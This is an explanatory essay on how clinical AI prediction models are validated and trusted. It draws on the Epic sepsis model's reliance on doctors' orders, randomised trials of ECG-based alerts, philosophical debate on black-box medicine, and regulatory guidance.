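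The treatment evidence would be easier to interpret with a comparison group. Patients often begin treatment when they are at their worst, and some would improve without it. EXPLORER-HCM, a larger trial, randomly assigned patients to mavacamten or a placebo. Running a detector on ECGs from both groups would show how much of the fall in the score comes from the drug. Comparing treated patients who took the same dose but whose obstruction eased by different amounts would help separate the drug's effect on the obstruction from its direct effect on the ECG.

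## Evidence from clinics, and what it takes to trust a prediction

Hospitals already use disease predictions to decide whom to test and treat. The best-documented failure is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour from their record, which contains vital signs such as heart rate, but also drugs, tests and other evidence of what doctors have done.

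### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was correct. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients whom doctors had not treated promptly.

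Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked when the model predicts well. They searched 77,582 stays at the same hospital for the first order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis. This could be for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

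| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so in the last row an alert was no better than picking a patient at random.

A small example shows how a model can learn a doctor's suspicion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order a blood culture for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. A model that only checks for the order has an AUROC of

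0.5 + (40/50 − 95/950)/2 = 0.85

A model that predicts sepsis only from whether a doctor has ordered a culture gives every patient the same score before any culture is ordered, so its AUROC at that point is 0.5. The order is a shortcut because it predicts sepsis through how staff treat the patient, but it also carries information about the patient, since the doctor may have ordered the culture after noticing a fever. External validation could easily miss this shortcut, because it would work at any hospital where doctors order cultures for the same reasons.

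Doctors' orders don't explain the whole fall in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less information of every kind. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is only a rough estimate of how much Epic's model lost because it relied on doctors' behaviour, since the two models also differed in other ways.

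The 0.47 may also understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each stay's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours. If the researchers counted scores up to discharge for patients without sepsis, as they seem to have done, those patients had many more chances of a high score. A useless model with a 1% chance of raising an alert for any patient in any hour would flag 58% of the patients it scored for 86 hours and 4% of those it scored for four. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same imbalance affected both.

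Whatever the exact figure, the practical objection is that an alert gives the doctor no new information if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that the data which make a model accurate can enter the record too late to help.

Drugs and pacemakers alter an ECG, so a network could also score well by recognising patients whose heart disease a doctor has already found and treated, even though the ECG doesn't include the doctor's orders.

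### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The original was a weighted sum with the same weights at every hospital, whereas the new version combines many decision trees, and each health system trains it on its own patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 validation, had criticised the original's reliance on billing codes as "imprecise". In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the original.

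*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. Counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. This is good evidence that version 2 depends much less on doctors having already acted.

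Version 2 of the sepsis model still produces many false alarms. When the alert was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model, while 95 had version 2.

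Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of a sepsis prediction model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, without showing doctors the scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across 198,494 visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The full group was easier to rank because about two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis.

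Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure that rises with the share of flagged patients who are truly ill increased from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could happen if the remaining patients were sicker and so harder to tell apart. The drop in AUROC therefore isn't clear evidence that the model relies on the order, although its inputs still include drugs and procedures.

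The labels are a harder problem. Under Sepsis-3, as both validations applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as not having it. A model trained on these labels is partly predicting what doctors will do, even if its inputs include no orders. Alerts can also affect the labels, because a doctor who sees one may order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but sepsis rates at their four sites did not change after version 2 arrived. The silent test in Boston avoids this effect because doctors did not see the alerts.

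The definition also affects what counts as an early warning. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In Wong and colleagues' validation, the median warning before onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours. At the lower end, a warning can come before the labelled onset and still be hours later than when clinicians would recommend starting antibiotics.

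Sepsis alerts can still help in practice. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to standard care, either alone or with a sepsis warning in the record and a message to the pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (median 24.1 versus 22.5). The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist's involvement, and a prompt may speed up treatment even when the doctor already suspects sepsis.

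### Randomised trials of ECG models

EAGLE, a randomised trial led by Xiaoxi Yao and published in 2021, tested the Mayo Clinic detector of weak pumping. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to see the detector's results (181 clinicians) or to work as usual without them (177 clinicians). The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG during routine care, and the software analysed every ECG in both groups. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days.

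Mayo Clinic reports in *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* that screening led to five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients than usual care, and 43% more among patients with a positive result. Among these patients, Mayo Clinic Platform reports that 49.6% had an echocardiogram with the AI results and 38.1% without them, a 30% increase in scans. Since diagnoses rose by at least as much, the extra scans found weak hearts about as often as the scans doctors would have ordered anyway. Extra scans of randomly chosen patients would have found far fewer.

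The trial tested the network together with email prompts to doctors. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that doctors received an email about each positive result suggesting an echocardiogram, and further emails if they neither ordered one nor explained why not. The trial's outcome was diagnosis, so it shows that the alerts helped doctors find more weak hearts, but not that the patients lived longer.

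Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) measured deaths in a trial in Taiwan of a model that uses the ECG to predict a patient's risk of dying. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives the design and results. The trial assigned 15,965 patients individually, all under the care of 39 physicians. In one group, the physician received the model's report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of this group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower with the warnings (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval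 0.53 to 0.90).

Because patients were assigned individually, the same physician could have patients in both groups. A physician who learned from the warnings what a dangerous ECG looks like might have treated the control patients better too, which would make the measured benefit too small.

Other trials have been less favourable. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial among hospital inpatients, 17.1% of the alert group had an echocardiogram, compared with 17.3% of the control group. Deaths within 30 days were also about equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%. These were secondary outcomes, but they show how much the benefit of an alert depends on whether doctors act differently because of it.

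*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, describes a trial by Hill and colleagues of software that picks people for atrial fibrillation tests in English primary care. Among high-risk people, doctors diagnosed a rhythm disorder in 5.63% of the screening group and 4.93% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who took the tests, the figure was 9.41%. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the full groups, because people who accept a test may differ from those who don't.

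Even a positive trial doesn't show why the model works. The Taiwanese model could have lowered the death rate by detecting failing hearts, or by picking out old and frail patients who benefited from closer attention. A trial would need a third group, whose doctors received warnings based on age and routine blood tests, to distinguish these possibilities. The model could also succeed by using a shortcut. If it recognised the emergency ward's ECG machine, it would flag sicker patients in both groups, and the warnings might save lives as long as the ward kept that machine.

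### Is accuracy enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has never required an explanation before using something that works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it acted, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They have also adopted treatments because the mechanism seemed plausible, then found in trials that the treatments were useless or harmful. London concludes that hospitals should ask for proof that a model is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and should use it only for that task.

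The sepsis case partly supports him. Careful validation was enough to show that the model performed badly, without anyone having to explain its weights. But Kamran and colleagues knew which validation to do because they understood how a doctor's suspicion gets into the record. The model's AUROC over the whole stay was 0.87, which might have satisfied a hospital that asked only for accuracy. Deciding which accuracy figure mattered required causal knowledge about the hospital, though not about the biology of sepsis.

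The comparison with aspirin is also weak because a model's accuracy may depend on a hospital's rules, whereas aspirin acts on the body, which doesn't change when those rules do. Suppose the hospital in the culture example decides to order cultures for everyone with a fever, so that 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis and 475 of the other 950 now have one. The AUROC of the model that checks for the order drops from 0.85 to 0.70, although neither the patients nor the model has changed. An earlier validation, however thorough, would not have predicted this drop. Aspirin has also been tested in trials, whereas most disease models have only accuracy figures. The closest equivalents to those trials for models are EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial.

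In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend trust in opaque models on slightly different grounds. They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a history of successful use. They add that a justified belief doesn't by itself settle what the doctor should do.

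A history of use is weak evidence unless someone has measured the results. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the Epic model when the Michigan researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Reliability also depends on where a model is used and for what purpose. Version 2 needed very different alert levels in different health systems, and the weak-pumping detector missed a much larger share of weak hearts in an outside test than at the Mayo Clinic. Durán and Jongsma can accommodate this by treating each hospital's use as a separate process with its own record. But then a hospital adopting a model has to establish much of the model's reliability itself, unless something else, such as knowledge of the mechanism, gives it reason to think that what the model detects is also present in its own patients.

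In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson (2007) argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence that a mechanism links them. They require both because a correlation could come from a confounder, and a mechanism could be too weak to matter or be cancelled out by another. Critics reply that a large randomised trial can establish a cause without a separate account of the mechanism.

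Two mechanisms are easy to confuse in ECG alerts. In the first, a doctor reads the alert in an email and orders a scan, which can change the patient's outcome. In the second, the diseased heart alters the ECG trace, which changes the score. EAGLE provides evidence for the first, because scans increased among patients with a positive result and diagnoses increased with them. That satisfies Russo and Williamson's requirement for the claim that the alerts cause more diagnoses, even without any knowledge of the network. It doesn't support the claim that the score rises because the ventricle is failing, which needs evidence such as changes in the ECG when the heart recovers.

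London is therefore right about the decision to keep using an alert in a hospital that has tested it and continues to check it. His argument is weaker when the alert moves to another hospital or the original hospital changes its practices, because someone then has to judge whether the old evidence still applies. A claim about how disease affects the heart needs evidence beyond accurate predictions.

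### What different uses require

A model that ranks patients for a further test needs to put enough of the people who will fall ill near the top of the list. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, half are aged 40 and half are aged 70, and the older half are at much higher risk. Suppose a clinic can offer regular scans to 5,000 of them. A model that has learned only to estimate age would pick the 70-year-olds, who include 1,000 of the 1,100 people who will fall ill. Choosing at random would include about 550. Age is therefore a good proxy for this purpose, and the scans correct the model's mistakes.

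The clinic should still compare the model with ranking patients by date of birth, which would produce the same list for free. It should also test the model on the patients it will rank, at the time it will rank them, and count the cost of unnecessary scans. The 100 people the age-based list misses are all 40 years old, so a good overall result can hide a complete failure in one group. A shortcut such as the portable machine might work too, but the clinic would have to keep checking that the machine is still used more often for sicker patients.

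A model used to tell people their risk must be calibrated, which means that among people told 20%, about 20 in 100 fall ill. AUROC doesn't measure this. If a model doubled every predicted risk, so that 10% became 20%, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients wouldn't change. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the sepsis model doesn't mean a 60% risk, and they found its calibration relatively poor. Hospitals also need to check calibration in their own patients, because the same ECG can indicate a higher risk where the disease is more common.

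A model that relies on a proxy can be perfectly calibrated and still give a patient less information than they might think. The age-based model gives every 70-year-old a risk of 20%, which is correct on average. Suppose their ECGs also contain the sign of disease from the earlier example, present in 60% of those who will fall ill and 20% of those who won't. The risk is then 43% for a 70-year-old with the sign and 11% for one without it. A patient told that the 20% came from an ECG may reasonably assume that it reflects the condition of their heart, when the model has used only their age.

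Choosing a treatment requires estimating how the patient would do with and without it, and knowing that the patient is at high risk isn't enough. Suppose the pacemaker that makes the two sides of the ventricle contract together lowers the risk of a hospital admission from 30% to 15% in patients with an electrical block, doesn't help anyone else, and causes a serious complication in 5% of everyone treated. A model that estimates age selects 100 older patients, 20 of whom have a block. Treating all of them would prevent three admissions and cause five complications, while treating 100 patients with a block would prevent 15 admissions and also cause five complications.

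Even if the age-based model had predicted admissions accurately, it would still have led doctors to do more harm than good. The pneumonia model is dangerous for a related reason, because it rated patients with asthma as low risk when their treatment had lowered their risk. A doctor choosing a treatment therefore needs evidence from a trial that compares treatments, and evidence that the score identifies the patients who benefit. Knowing the mechanism helps to choose which score to test, but a trial can show that a proposed mechanism doesn't matter in practice.

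Claiming a biological discovery requires the most evidence about what the model has learned. SleepFM's high AUROC for prostate cancer, for example, doesn't establish that the tumour affects sleep. To claim that it does, researchers would need to find the association among men of the same age, replicate it in patients recorded elsewhere, identify the sleep feature that accounts for it, and show how a tumour could produce that feature. Where possible, they should also test the effect of an intervention, such as by recording the patients again after treatment. A trial in which the model's alerts led to earlier cancer diagnoses would be valuable to patients, but it wouldn't establish whether the tumour affects sleep.

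Regulators focus on performance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation* (2017), asks developers to show that the software's output is validly associated with the condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that it performs as intended in the target population. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts, adds that developers should keep test data independent of training data, run tests that reflect clinical conditions, and monitor models after release. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups and planning how to monitor performance. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires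 manufacturers to collect evidence throughout a device's life, and the AI Act of 2024 adds requirements on representative data and monitoring, though these don't yet apply to medical devices. None of these documents makes a known mechanism a general condition of approval, so a developer can meet the Forum's requirement for a valid association with a well-supported correlation.
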